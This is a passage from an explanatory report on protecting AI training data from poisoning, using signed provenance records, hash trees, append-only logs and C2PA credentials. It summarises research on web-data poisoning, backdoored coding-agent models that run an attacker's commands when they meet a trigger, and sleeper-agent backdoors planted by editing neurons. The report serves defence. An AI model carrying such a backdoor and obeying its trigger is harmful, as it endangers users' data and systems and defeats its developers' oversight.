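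The hash check does not prevent frontrunning, because Wikipedia would calculate the hash from the poisoned article and every user's copy would match it. The paper proposes copying articles in random order, or holding the snapshot back while trusted moderators undo bad edits. Lengthening the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share caught in time from 50% to 90% of the edits that moderators eventually undo. An attacker could still choose a neglected article, or make a change that looks valid to a human reader.

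More detailed provenance could also help here. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so if a dataset recorded each article's version number, users could later check whether a volunteer had undone that edit.

### What has changed since 2023

Carlini and colleagues told the publishers what they had found, and six datasets now come with hashes of their images: LAION-400M, three parts of the larger LAION-5B, and two versions of Conceptual Captions. They also added hash checking to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains, but users have to turn it on. Three other datasets, released after the paper first appeared, came without hashes.

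Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older datasets of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes before the study, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could check them. One version of LAION-5B also had hashes, but they covered the addresses and captions, so they couldn't reveal a change to the image itself.

A similar mistake affected AI coding agents, programs that write software and run commands. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2026. Four major agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, requested add-ons by the hash of a reviewed version but never checked that the code they received was that version. Before relying on hashes, an operator should therefore alter a test file to see whether the software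 rejects it.

Meanwhile, there is now stronger reason to worry about public web text. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining text survived later training, even though their attacker could only add web documents and knew nothing about the model's design or how its developers would train it afterwards.

Agents create another route for poison from public pages. Developers increasingly have a strong model carry out tasks on live websites, then train a cheaper model on recordings of what it did. Someone who controls one of those websites can influence the recordings without editing a dataset directly.

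### Poison published in the open

Some people openly poison training data as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reported in August 2026 on an online movement that publishes false or corrupted material, hoping AI companies will train on it. Its members want future models to become so unreliable that people stop using them.

The campaign is meant to make models worse at everything, which would take an enormous amount of text. It might have more success with obscure subjects. Its existence shows that people are trying to damage models, but not that they have made any model worse.

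A provenance record wouldn't show anything wrong with such a page, because its author wrote it and nobody altered it on the way to the dataset. Archives such as Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, also have no trusted original to compare a page with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would force an attacker to control more sites, but it would also exclude honest material that appears only once, including most hospital reports.

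### Dishonest contributors and intruders

A dishonest contributor doesn't need expired domains or careful timing. If Hospital 17's own data manager writes the 250 poisoned reports, the hospital's software signs them like any others, and the provenance record is the same as it would be for clean data. The record may deter the data manager, but it can't show that the reports are poisoned.

An intruder at an honest hospital can achieve the same result by getting in before the software signs the reports, or by stealing the signing key. Attackers have already targeted software developers in a very similar way. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes an attack that took place on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, on 5 June 2026. The attackers used a contributor's compromised account to add malicious files to one of Microsoft's projects. The files were designed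 to steal passwords and keys from any developer who opened the project in VS Code, a popular code editor, or in one of several AI coding tools. GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories (project folders).

The attack used Miasma, a worm that copies itself from one victim to the next. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* traces Miasma to an earlier worm that the same group released in September 2025 on npm, a public collection of JavaScript software. In the 2026 campaign, the attackers also published malicious packages using hijacked credentials, so the packages carried valid provenance signatures.

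Miasma spread malicious code, not poisoned training data, but the attackers got past the signatures by taking over trusted accounts, and the same approach would work on a hospital's upload account. Poisoned data might even take longer to notice, because malicious code has to do something when it runs, such as contact the attacker's server, while a poisoned report sits in storage until somebody trains a model.

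### Labelling contractors and insiders

The company that labels reports as urgent or not urgent could poison the training data without changing the reports. A dishonest employee there could label every report that contains a chosen phrase as not urgent, and the model might learn to ignore urgent cases whenever the phrase appears. Hospital 17's signatures would all remain valid because they cover only the text, and the labels are in a separate file.

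The operator can ask the contractor to sign its labels, but a signature wouldn't show that a label was wrong when the employee entered it. A better way to check the labels is to send some reports to two companies and compare their answers, though this would work only if the sample happened to include the reports with the chosen phrase.

An insider on the operator's processing team is in a stronger position, because the team's engineers remove duplicates and convert files for all 1,000,000 documents after the software has checked the hospitals' signatures. The insider could add 250 documents that no hospital sent. A complete lineage record would reveal this, because the new documents would have no source files. Changes to existing reports would be harder to spot, since conversion changes every file anyway. To find such changes, somebody would have to rerun the recorded program on the original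 reports and compare the results.

That safeguard fails if the insider can also write the record. An engineer with access to the operator's signing key could invent source files for the 250 documents, or sign a false description of the conversion. The hash check for image lists has the same limitation. Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who compile a dataset and those who write the download software are honest, and say that a compromised publisher could put poison in the list. They recommend public logs of what each publisher has released, so that a publisher can't quietly give different versions to different users.

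### Sites that distribute datasets and models

Many operators start with a dataset or model from a public site. According to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub host models with minimal vetting. Anyone can take a well-known model, train it further and publish the resulting checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters).

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Microsoft, warn in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution in coding agents. An attacker could then run commands on the user's computer from elsewhere.

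Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which was published the same month and reports a detailed experiment of this kind. The team fine-tuned two open models on poisoned data and tested them in three coding tools. When the agent came across the trigger during its work, for example in a file it had opened, the model issued a command the attacker had chosen, and the tool carried it out. The team tried commands that threatened the secrecy, accuracy and availability of the user's data. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

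Some of the poisoned models also did better than the clean ones on standard tests, which would give people a reason to download them. But fine-tuning on the poisoned data alone made the models worse at programming, and the team needed a further stage of training to repair the damage. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents take more work to backdoor than ordinary chat models.

Their attacker also has far more control than a contributor to a pool, because it chooses all the data and runs the training. The intruder at Hospital 17 can do neither. The 96.2% is therefore a good guide to the danger of downloading a stranger's model, but not to the danger of accepting a stranger's data. The attacker loses some control after publishing the model, since it can't choose who downloads it or which tool they use. But the team found that the backdoor could be made to work across several tools.

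An attacker with the model file may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the model. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could detect the edits. A provenance record that covered only the training data would be accurate and complete but would not reveal the backdoor. The edited file would have a different hash from the developer's original, so the record needs to cover the finished model too.

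### Malicious code in a model file

People can easily confuse poisoned models with model files that contain malicious code. Some model file formats can include program instructions that run as soon as somebody opens the file. These instructions can steal passwords even if the model itself works perfectly and nobody ever prompts it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate threat from model poisoning, in which the model has learned to behave maliciously when its input contains the trigger.

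The defences also differ. Security software can search a file for program instructions, and developers can use formats that don't allow any. Neither helps against a backdoor, because it is spread through the same numbers that hold everything else the model has learned. Syros and colleagues note that there is no established way to certify that a downloaded checkpoint has no backdoor. A clean malware scan is useful evidence that the file is free of malicious code, but an operator can infer almost nothing from it about the training data.

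The distinction also matters when judging how common poisoning is. Miasma is a documented attack on real victims, but it used code. The backdoors in coding agents and the attacks on LAION-400M are laboratory demonstrations. The protest campaign is real, but its effect is unknown. It is clear that attackers can take over accounts and publish under trusted names, and that poisoned data can change a model, but none of the incidents here involved both.

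### Which entry points leave a trace

The table assumes that every contributor signs its data, that the operator records each processing step, and that somebody actually checks the record.

| Entry point | Attacker | Evidence | Would the record differ from that of clean data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address in a published list | Buyer of an expired domain | Demonstration by Carlini and colleagues; they found no real attack | Yes, if the list has a hash from before the change. Harmless changes also cause a mismatch |
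| Page in a scheduled snapshot | Someone who edits just before copying | Estimate by Carlini and colleagues; they made no edits | The hash would match. A version number would let users find edits that volunteers later undid |
| Ordinary public page | The page's author | Demonstration by Hu and colleagues; open campaign reported by TechRadar | No |
| Contributor | A dishonest contributor | Reasoning | No |
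| Honest contributor, before signing or with a stolen key | Intruder | Real attacks on software, described by Kurmi and NSFOCUS | No |
| Honest contributor's data, after signing | Intruder | Reasoning | Yes, the signature would fail |
| Labelling | Contractor's employee | Reasoning | No, if the employee enters false labels. Yes, if someone changes signed labels later |
| Processing | Insider | Reasoning | Yes, if documents have no source or a repeat of the step gives a different result. No, if the insider can forge the entries convincingly |
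| Site that distributes datasets | The dataset's publisher, or an intruder at the site | Warning by Minnich and colleagues | No, if the publisher added the poison. Yes, if an intruder changed a signed dataset |
| Site that distributes models | The model's publisher, or someone who alters another developer's model | Demonstrations by Syros and colleagues and by Microsoft | No, if the publisher planted the backdoor and signed the model. Yes, if someone altered a model that its developer had signed |

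## Record the origin of data and sign the record

The operator can notice that an insider has added 250 documents that no hospital sent only if it has a record of where the other 1,000,000 came from. It has to build that record as the data arrive, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it after an attack. The basic methods are old and require few resources. It is much harder to keep the record accurate while the data change, and to get 40 organisations to contribute to it properly.

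### Six steps from the hospital to the pool

The operator first checks that Hospital 17 exists and that the person registering a key works there, then issues the certificate. It should also agree with the hospital on which departments will send reports and roughly how many reports to expect. A separate key for each department is sensible because someone who steals one can then sign only that department's reports. Careful identity checks deter Sybil attacks by making it harder to invent ten hospitals, but they don't stop a dishonest employee of a real hospital.

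Next, the operator chooses the unit to record. Suppose each hospital sends 100 reports a night for 250 nights, or 25,000 in total. If Hospital 17 signs the whole dataset once, correcting one spelling mistake invalidates the signature, and a failed check doesn't show which report changed. If it signs every report, a failed check identifies the exact file, but the hospital needs 25,000 signatures. Signing each night's batch is a compromise that takes 250 signatures and narrows a failed check to 100 reports.

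The hospital's software then hashes the reports. Both sides have to agree on the exact format, because even an extra space changes the hash. The hashes should cover everything the model will learn from, including the labels. If a contractor marks reports as urgent or not urgent, it should sign a hash of each report and its label together, so that nobody can change the label later or move it to another report.

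If the software signs a report as soon as the radiologist closes it, an intruder has to get in before then or take over the software. If a server instead signs the day's batch at midnight, the intruder has all day to change the files. The manifest for each batch should also give the number of reports and the hash of the previous night's manifest, so that the operator can notice a missing batch as well as an altered one.

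The manifest then goes into an append-only log, where people can add entries but can't change existing ones without others being able to tell. The log records the order in which batches arrived.

The last step is to verify each batch when it arrives. The operator recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and certificate, and sets aside any batch that fails. One check isn't enough, because somebody could later alter the files in storage. The NSA advises verifying the database's certificate before every training run. If that check fails, the operator should abort the training and audit the whole database.

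### A hash tree with eight reports

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines many hashes into one. This makes it possible to sign each batch and still check a single report.

With eight reports, for example, the software first hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left.

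```
                  root
            /              \
        h1234              h5678
       /     \            /     \
     h12     h34        h56     h78
    /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Suppose the chest X-ray report is number 3. Someone who has the report and the signed root needs only three more hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, to check it. They hash the report to get h3, then combine h3 with h4 to get h34, h34 with h12 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5678 to get the root. If this root matches the signed one, the report is exactly the one the hospital put in the tree, because changing one letter would change every hash along the path.

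Doubling the number of reports adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Three doublings of a single report give eight, so a proof for one of eight reports has three hashes. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576, which is just enough for the pool's 1,000,000 documents, so a proof for any of them takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With 10,000,000 documents, a proof would need only 24 hashes.

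The tree also helps locate a change. If two copies of the pool have different roots, the operator can compare the two hashes below the root, follow the branch that differs, and repeat. After 20 levels, the operator reaches the altered report.

Hospital 17 can therefore build a small tree each night and sign only the root. It makes 250 signatures instead of 25,000, and the operator can still check any single report.

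### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

The administrator of an ordinary database can usually edit old entries. An append-only log makes such edits detectable, typically by storing the entries in a hash tree. The log's operator publishes a new signed root after each addition.

If 40 hospitals each send 100 reports a day, the log might grow from 900,000 reports on Monday to 904,000 on Tuesday. Anyone who saved Monday's root can ask for a consistency proof, a list of about 20 hashes showing that Tuesday's tree contains all the entries in Monday's tree, unchanged and in the same order. A keeper that has altered an old entry can't produce a valid proof.

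This works only if somebody outside the operator's control saved Monday's root. Otherwise an insider with the signing key could alter an entry, rebuild the tree and sign the new root. A dishonest operator might also show one log to the hospitals and another to an auditor. The hospitals can guard against both by saving the roots they receive and comparing them with each other. The NSA likewise recommends a signed, append-only record of data changes so that manipulation by any single party can be detected.

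An append-only log is awkward when the operator has to delete data. NSA acknowledges that databases sometimes need to delete old data, and the law may require a hospital to delete a patient's records. The usual solution is to keep the reports in ordinary storage and put only their hashes in the log.

Even a hash can reveal what a short report says. Someone with access to the log could hash a few thousand likely phrasings of "no fracture" and look for a match. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number to each report before hashing it, and storing the number with the report. If it later deletes both, nobody can practically connect the remaining hash to the patient.

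### How ordinary processing breaks lineage

The operator cleans, deduplicates, merges and sometimes rewrites the hospitals' reports before training. Each of these steps needs a different kind of lineage entry.

Cleaning is the easiest case because each new file usually has one source. The lineage entry should give the cleaning program's exact version and settings so that an auditor can repeat the step. It should also list the reports the program removed, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a missing report was filtered out or lost.

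Deduplication is harder to record. Suppose Hospitals 5 and 17 both send the same report because a patient moved between them, and the program keeps Hospital 5's copy. If the lineage entry names only Hospital 5, anyone who later tries to remove all of Hospital 17's data will miss the report. The entry needs to name both hospitals and the rule used to choose which copy to keep. For near-duplicates, it should also include the hashes of the discarded versions, because the version kept may be the one that somebody altered.

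When the operator merges records from several hospitals into one patient history, listing the sources for the whole history helps, but finding which hospital supplied a false test result would still take a lot of searching. Recording a source for each item would let someone trace the result to that hospital.

Synthetic rewriting makes data the hardest to trace. An operator might ask a language model to paraphrase every report to remove identifying details. This changes the wording so much that nobody can reliably match a new report to its original by comparing the text. An auditor can reliably link the two only if the software records the link during rewriting, along with the hash of the original, the hash of the model, the instructions and the settings. Even then, the auditor may not be able to repeat the step exactly, because a language model's output is often partly random.

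The problem gets worse if the operator trains a model on the whole pool and has it write 10,000 reports from scratch. Each report then has 1,000,000 sources, and a list of them all would be accurate but useless for tracing. It would be more practical to treat the model as a contributor with its own provenance and to label everything it writes.

### VAMP, a design for signed training data

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) combines many of these methods in a system called VAMP. The Microsoft Research team adapted VAMP from AMP, an earlier system for authenticating photographs, video and audio. They argue that statistical detectors will always miss some poison and raise false alarms, whereas a hash check gives a definite answer, though only about whether anyone has changed the file.

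In VAMP, the creator of a dataset publishes a signed manifest containing the dataset's hashes. The supplier of the training software does the same. Before training, the developer checks every signature and hash, then publishes a manifest for the finished model that points to the manifests of the data and software. Users of the model can follow these pointers to the original sources.

A manifest's main fields are an identifier, the location of a master copy, the file format, the copyright, the hashes, and the manifests of any objects from which the object derives. The team took these fields from AMP, renaming one and adding none. A manifest can record lineage, since a dataset or model can point to several sources, but it has no dedicated field for who labelled the data or which filters the data passed through.

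VAMP can hash a small file as a whole, or split a large one into chunks and hash each separately. The chunks can match minibatches, the small groups of examples that a model processes at each training step. The training program can then check each minibatch just before using it, which leaves an intruder very little time to swap the data after the check.

Developers often try several minibatch sizes, so VAMP needs a set of hashes for each. For 1,000,000 reports in minibatches of 64, 128 and 256, this takes 27,345 hashes, or less than one megabyte. A bigger limitation is that VAMP assumes the program shuffles the order of whole minibatches. If it shuffles individual reports, the chunks no longer match the hashes, and a hash tree over single reports is more suitable.

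The manifest or its hash also goes into a ledger, an append-only log that runs inside a trusted execution environment (a protected part of a processor). The ledger returns a receipt that people can check later without contacting the ledger. Stokes and colleagues point out that the ledger preserves the order of publication. A signature alone relies on the signer's clock, which an attacker may have set to the wrong time.

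VAMP's design depends on the assumption that all of its computing infrastructure is secure, including the operating systems, software tools, manifest database, ledger and certificate authorities. Stokes and colleagues consider this reasonable because the people who build and run VAMP treat security as their main concern. The assumption may be reasonable for the central service, but it is much less so for 40 hospitals, whose computers create the data and hold the signing keys.

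An intruder inside Hospital 17 or a dishonest engineer at the operator would violate this assumption, and VAMP would then certify the poisoned data. The team built the system as a web service but didn't test it against a poisoning attack. In their conclusion, they present VAMP as a defence against only one class of data poisoning, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title.

### What the standards record

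If each of the 40 hospitals writes manifests in its own format, the operator's software won't be able to read them. Several standards offer a common format, though they have rather different purposes.

W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium adopted in 2013, is the most general of these standards. It describes entities, activities and agents. For the chest X-ray report, the original and the converted version would each be an entity, the conversion would be an activity, and the operator would be the agent responsible. Links record that the conversion used the original and generated the converted version. PROV describes lineage very well, but anyone can use it to write a false description.

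Software developers list the components of a program in a bill of materials, so that its users can find out whether a flaw discovered in one component affects them. Two formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover models and datasets.

| Standard | Maintainer and version | What it describes | Hashes and signatures | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | World Wide Web Consortium, 2013 | Files, processing steps and the people or organisations responsible | Neither is part of the core model | Its main purpose |
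| Data Provenance Standards | Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies; version 1.0, 2024 | The source, history and permitted uses of a dataset | Mainly descriptive | Links to source datasets |
| Croissant | MLCommons, an industry and research group; version 1.0, 2024 | The files, fields and layout of a dataset, in a form that training software can load | File hashes | Limited |
| SPDX | Linux Foundation; version 3.0, 2024 | Software, models and datasets, including how people collected and prepared the data | Hashes; signatures usually separate | Links such as "trained on" |
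| CycloneDX | OWASP, a software security foundation; machine learning added in version 1.5, 2023 | Software, models and datasets | Hashes and an optional signature | A pedigree field for earlier versions |
| Model Signing | Open Source Security Foundation; version 1.0, 2025 | The files that make up a model | A hash of each file and a signature over the whole list | None |

An operator would probably need more than one of these. Croissant could describe each hospital's dataset, PROV could record the processing, and Model Signing could protect the finished model. The operator would also have to sign the descriptions, because an intruder who can edit an unsigned description can invent any history for a file.

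### Incomplete and incorrect documentation

Good formats don't help much if people leave the fields blank or fill them in wrongly. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the tools then in use and found that each method handled a different part of the problem. It concluded that "no complete system for data provenance exists".

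They describe a trade-off between coverage, detail and accuracy. Common Crawl covers a huge amount of the web accurately, but records little beyond the address, the time of copying and the page itself. Hugging Face also covers a vast amount, but its documentation is uneven and often incorrect because it relies on loosely organised volunteers. The Data Provenance Initiative, a project by AI and legal experts, is detailed and accurate, but covers far fewer datasets because the experts must document them by hand.

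Provenance problems are worst in datasets made by combining hundreds of others, because the original provenance is often lost along the way. So a developer who learns that one small dataset is poisoned may be unable to find out which larger collections include it.

Developers also have a reason not to disclose their training data. Longpre and colleagues note that disclosure can make a lawsuit more likely, and suggest that governments offer some legal protection in return. They also warn that a demanding standard could impose excessive costs on small organisations and benefit large companies, while a poor one could create a false sense of security.

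Some of this has changed since 2024. Croissant and SPDX 3.0 gave publishers a structured way to describe datasets, and OASIS, a standards organisation, took up the Data & Trust Alliance's work in 2025. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary can show that a model was trained on a particular large collection, but it isn't detailed enough to trace a single poisoned document. The tools have clearly improved, but the documentation people write with them may not have become more accurate.

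### What large federations and governments ask for

Large federations have mostly written their rules to protect privacy and data quality. In European data spaces, for example, organisations exchange data under common rules while keeping control of it. The EU's Data Governance Act requires companies that act as neutral go-betweens for such exchanges to log that activity. The log can help establish who supplied a dataset, but not whether its contents were genuine.

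The European Health Data Space will let researchers across the EU apply to use health records inside secure computing environments. The regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on research use apply from March 2029. Datasets collected with public money will need a quality and utility label, which covers details such as the data's source, completeness and any merging with other datasets. The label gives useful provenance for a whole dataset, but in the invented pool, the label for Hospital 17's 25,000 reports would look the same with or without the 250 poisoned ones.

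England's NHS Federated Data Platform gives each hospital trust a separate version of the same software for tasks such as scheduling operations and planning discharges. The published safeguards mainly cover who may see which data and for what purpose. Access records might help identify an employee who altered a patient's file, but a federation that wants signatures on individual training records would have to add them through its own contracts and software.

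Guidance published in May 2025 by the NSA and its partners recommends signing the original version of the data and having each later revision signed by the person who made it. If a team shares one key, the record shows only that someone on the team changed a file. Personal keys narrow this down to one engineer, or to whoever stole that engineer's key, and are a much stronger deterrent to insiders.

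The guidance also recommends that buyers of datasets and models consider requiring a formal certificate from the supplier that its systems are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier could honestly sign it while unaware that its data contains 250 poisoned documents. The requirement may still encourage the supplier to look harder for poisoned data, and the certificate gives the buyer something to rely on in a dispute. Both benefits are mostly lost when the data comes from an anonymous account on a public website.

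Data copied from the open web has no supplier to certify it. The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to examine such data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

### Which signature algorithm to use

The NSA recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data. Most digital signatures now in use rely on RSA or elliptic curves, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Someone who worked out Hospital 17's private key this way could sign poisoned reports in its name without entering its network.

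The US government has set deadlines for replacing these methods. According to Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026), a June 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers, on their most important systems by the end of 2031. NIST's wider schedule is in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026). It discourages RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, as Ivezic explains in *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), and disallows them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

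These deadlines don't bind every hospital, but waiting until 2035 would be risky. NIST has observed that earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years, according to *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026). Hospitals also depend on their suppliers. A review by the research organisation MITRE found that products were already shipping with post-quantum key exchange, which protects data in transit, but that post-quantum signatures lagged behind, according to *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026).

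The matter became more urgent in December 2026, when NSA called for an immediate move to new encryption after private warnings from leading AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some systems in current use, but the details are secret. Tsai (2026) collects the public reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. In these, British officials say there is no immediate threat, while Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, warns that people should assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

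Specialists disagree about what the NSA's advice implies. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from its wording that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the larger keys that the new advice allows. Hurst adds that operators should speed up the move either way. That seems right for a data pool too, since it would be odd to build a new signing system in 2027 around a method that may already be failing.

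The replacements have also come under scrutiny. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed recent results from Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition, starting with the most critical systems. Most of the first post-quantum signature standards rely on the mathematics of structured lattices, so NIST is looking for further methods with different foundations, according to Executive Gov, a news site about US government contracting. An operator should therefore be able to change algorithms without rebuilding the whole system. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness.

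Post-quantum signatures are larger than conventional ones. Slides by Regenscheid (2026), *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines*, list 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44, one of the new lattice methods, and 384 bytes for a common form of RSA. Signing all 1,000,000 reports individually would therefore take about 2.4 gigabytes instead of 0.4. Signing one hash tree per hospital per night takes 10,000 signatures, or about 24 megabytes, so this pool doesn't need to delay adopting post-quantum signatures because of their size.

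A signer that makes so few signatures could also consider SLH-DSA, a post-quantum method based on hashes instead of lattices. Its signatures are larger still, but in April 2026 NIST published a draft that adds versions for keys that sign only a limited number of times.

If somebody breaks a signature algorithm in 2032, they can forge a signature on a poisoned report and date it 2026. The operator can protect older records by signing the log's current root with a new algorithm before the old one fails. A forged report would then have no matching entry in the log for 2026. The log's hashes remain useful because quantum computers threaten them much less than they threaten RSA.

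### Stolen keys and late revocation

Even the best signature algorithm doesn't help if an attacker has the private key. Hospital 17 can keep its key in a hardware device that signs files but never reveals the key. A thief then can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but an intruder on the hospital's network may still be able to send poisoned reports to the device for signing. Limiting how many files the device will sign each night would make a large attack easier to notice. It would do little against an intruder who adds one or two reports a night, which over 250 nights is enough for a poisoning attack.

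When the hospital discovers that its key has been stolen, the certificate authority revokes the certificate so that everyone stops trusting it. Suppose a thief steals the key on 1 March and the hospital has the certificate revoked on 20 March. Over those 19 nights, 1,900 reports arrive with valid signatures, and the operator has to treat them all as suspect.

The thief can backdate a signature to any day, so without a log, all 25,000 of Hospital 17's reports are suspect. With an append-only log, the operator can still trust everything it logged before 1 March. The hospital may not know exactly when the theft happened, so it should choose the earliest plausible date.

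The operator also has to check for revocations again before training. A batch that passed on 10 March would fail on 21 March only if the software checks the current revocation list. Revoking a certificate has no effect on a model trained on 15 March.

### False entries with valid signatures

To catch a data manager who signs 250 invented reports, the operator needs to compare the record with evidence the data manager doesn't control.

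For X-rays, such evidence might come from the scanner. If each machine signs a list of the scans it performs, the operator can check that every report has a matching scan, which the 250 invented reports would lack. To avoid detection, the data manager would need access to both systems or would have to alter genuine reports instead of inventing new ones. Unlike ordinary signature checks, this kind of check can detect some poison, but it requires a second source that is hard to corrupt at the same time. Many types of data, such as essays and opinions on web pages, have no such source.

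The NSA advises checking whether metadata (the descriptive information about a dataset) are complete and consistent, which is easier to do. This check would catch an attacker who dates a report to a day when the department was closed, but a more careful attacker would evade it by copying the details of genuine reports.

### Contributors who can't comply

Some hospitals won't be able to sign anything. A small clinic, for example, may use old software and have no security staff. Almost every hospital also has archives from before the signing system existed, and signing them now would only make later changes detectable.

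The operator could refuse data that arrive unsigned, but the pool would then lose small and poorly funded hospitals and their patients. It is usually better to sign the data on arrival, as the NSA advises for datasets in general, and to record that nothing protected them before that point. The operator can then inspect data that arrived unsigned more closely, or exclude them when training its most sensitive models.

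Recording the clinic's reports as unsigned is safer than letting the operator hold the clinic's private key. Sharing the key is simpler and would give the reports valid signatures, but anyone with access to the operator's copy could sign reports in the clinic's name, and the record would attribute them to the clinic.

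## Decide what C2PA credentials can add

Some cameras and editing programs now sign the files they produce, so even a clinic with no signing system of its own could supply photographs with provenance. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA calls its signed manifests content credentials. Google's Pixel 10 phone and Sony's PXW-Z300 video camera support them, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*.

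C2PA designed its credentials to help people judge the pictures they see online. The credentials could also help someone who collects pictures for training, but the operator has to decide whether to require them and how far to trust a credential that passes its checks.

### The parts of a manifest

Suppose the 40 hospitals start sharing photographs of skin conditions as well as reports, and a nurse at Hospital 17 takes one with a C2PA camera. The camera writes a manifest and embeds it in the photograph. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), a manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a claim signature.

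Assertions are statements about the photograph, such as which camera took it, where it was taken, and what edits followed. One assertion holds a hash of the photograph, which ties the manifest to that photograph. C2PA calls this a hard binding.

The claim lists each assertion with its hash, so nobody can replace one without detection. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* describes a format in which the claim also separates assertions that the signer created from those that the software only gathered from elsewhere. An operator has less reason to rely on the gathered ones.

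The claim signature, a digital signature on the claim, comes with a certificate. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue certificates for cameras and software. The certificate on the nurse's photograph would therefore normally identify the camera or its maker, not the nurse or the hospital. The operator would still need the hospital's signature to confirm that the photograph came from Hospital 17.

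The camera can't hash the whole finished file, because the manifest containing the hash sits inside that file. It therefore leaves out part of the file, called an exclusion range. In one example in the specification, this range starts at byte 9,960 and covers 4,213 bytes.

A manifest can also name ingredients, the files from which somebody made the new one. Each ingredient may have its own manifest with its own ingredients, so the links can record a long lineage. If the nurse crops the photograph, the new manifest might look like this:

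```
Manifest of the cropped photograph
  Assertions
    - action: cropped
    - ingredient: the original photograph and its manifest
    - hash of the cropped file, minus the exclusion range
  Claim
    - a list of these assertions, with a hash of each
  Claim signature
    - made with the editing program's key, plus its certificate
```

### One photograph from camera to training set

A validator (a program that checks manifests) can confirm that nobody has changed the hashed part of the photograph's file since the camera signed it. It can also confirm that a trusted authority issued the certificate, but not that the photograph shows a real patient.

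The nurse then crops the picture to remove the patient's face. If the editing program supports C2PA, a validator can confirm that the cropped file hasn't changed since that program signed it, and can also check the signature on the camera's manifest. But the camera's hash was computed from the uncropped file, so the validator can't use it to check how the picture was edited. If someone altered the patient's skin and declared only a crop, the picture would still pass validation. The operator could catch this by comparing the two pictures, but only if the hospital had kept the original and was willing to share it.

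Cropping can also create a privacy problem, because the camera's manifest may include a thumbnail of the original picture in which the cropped-out face is still visible. The specification allows the editing program to remove the thumbnail assertion, but the new claim must record the removal.

If a nurse crops an image in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the manifest disappears or its hash stops matching. The operator sees a missing or broken credential and can't tell a harmless crop from an attack.

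The operator's software will probably resize the photograph before training, so the operator has to validate the credential on arrival and record the resizing in a new manifest or a lineage entry. Just before training, the operator can confirm that the resized file matches that record. The model receives only the pixels and the accompanying diagnosis, and the camera's signature never covered the diagnosis.

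### Credentials for datasets and models

Ingredients can be models as well as pictures. In *DECORAIT*, Balan, Black and colleagues (2023) used them to describe how a model was trained. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image-generating model, on a few photographs of one subject. The new model's manifest listed those photographs and the original model as ingredients, and the manifest of each picture it generated listed the new model. Someone with a generated picture could follow these links back to the training photographs.

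For larger datasets, a single manifest can cover a whole archive of images. VAMP links a model to its data in a similar way, and Atlas, a later system, borrows directly from C2PA.

Balan and colleagues built DECORAIT to let artists refuse the use of their work in training, or get paid for it. Since credentials often go missing, they also stored a perceptual hash of each image, which is a list of 256 numbers. They tested this on 1,000,000 images from LAION-400M. The system found the right record for 91.2% of the altered images and all of the unaltered ones.

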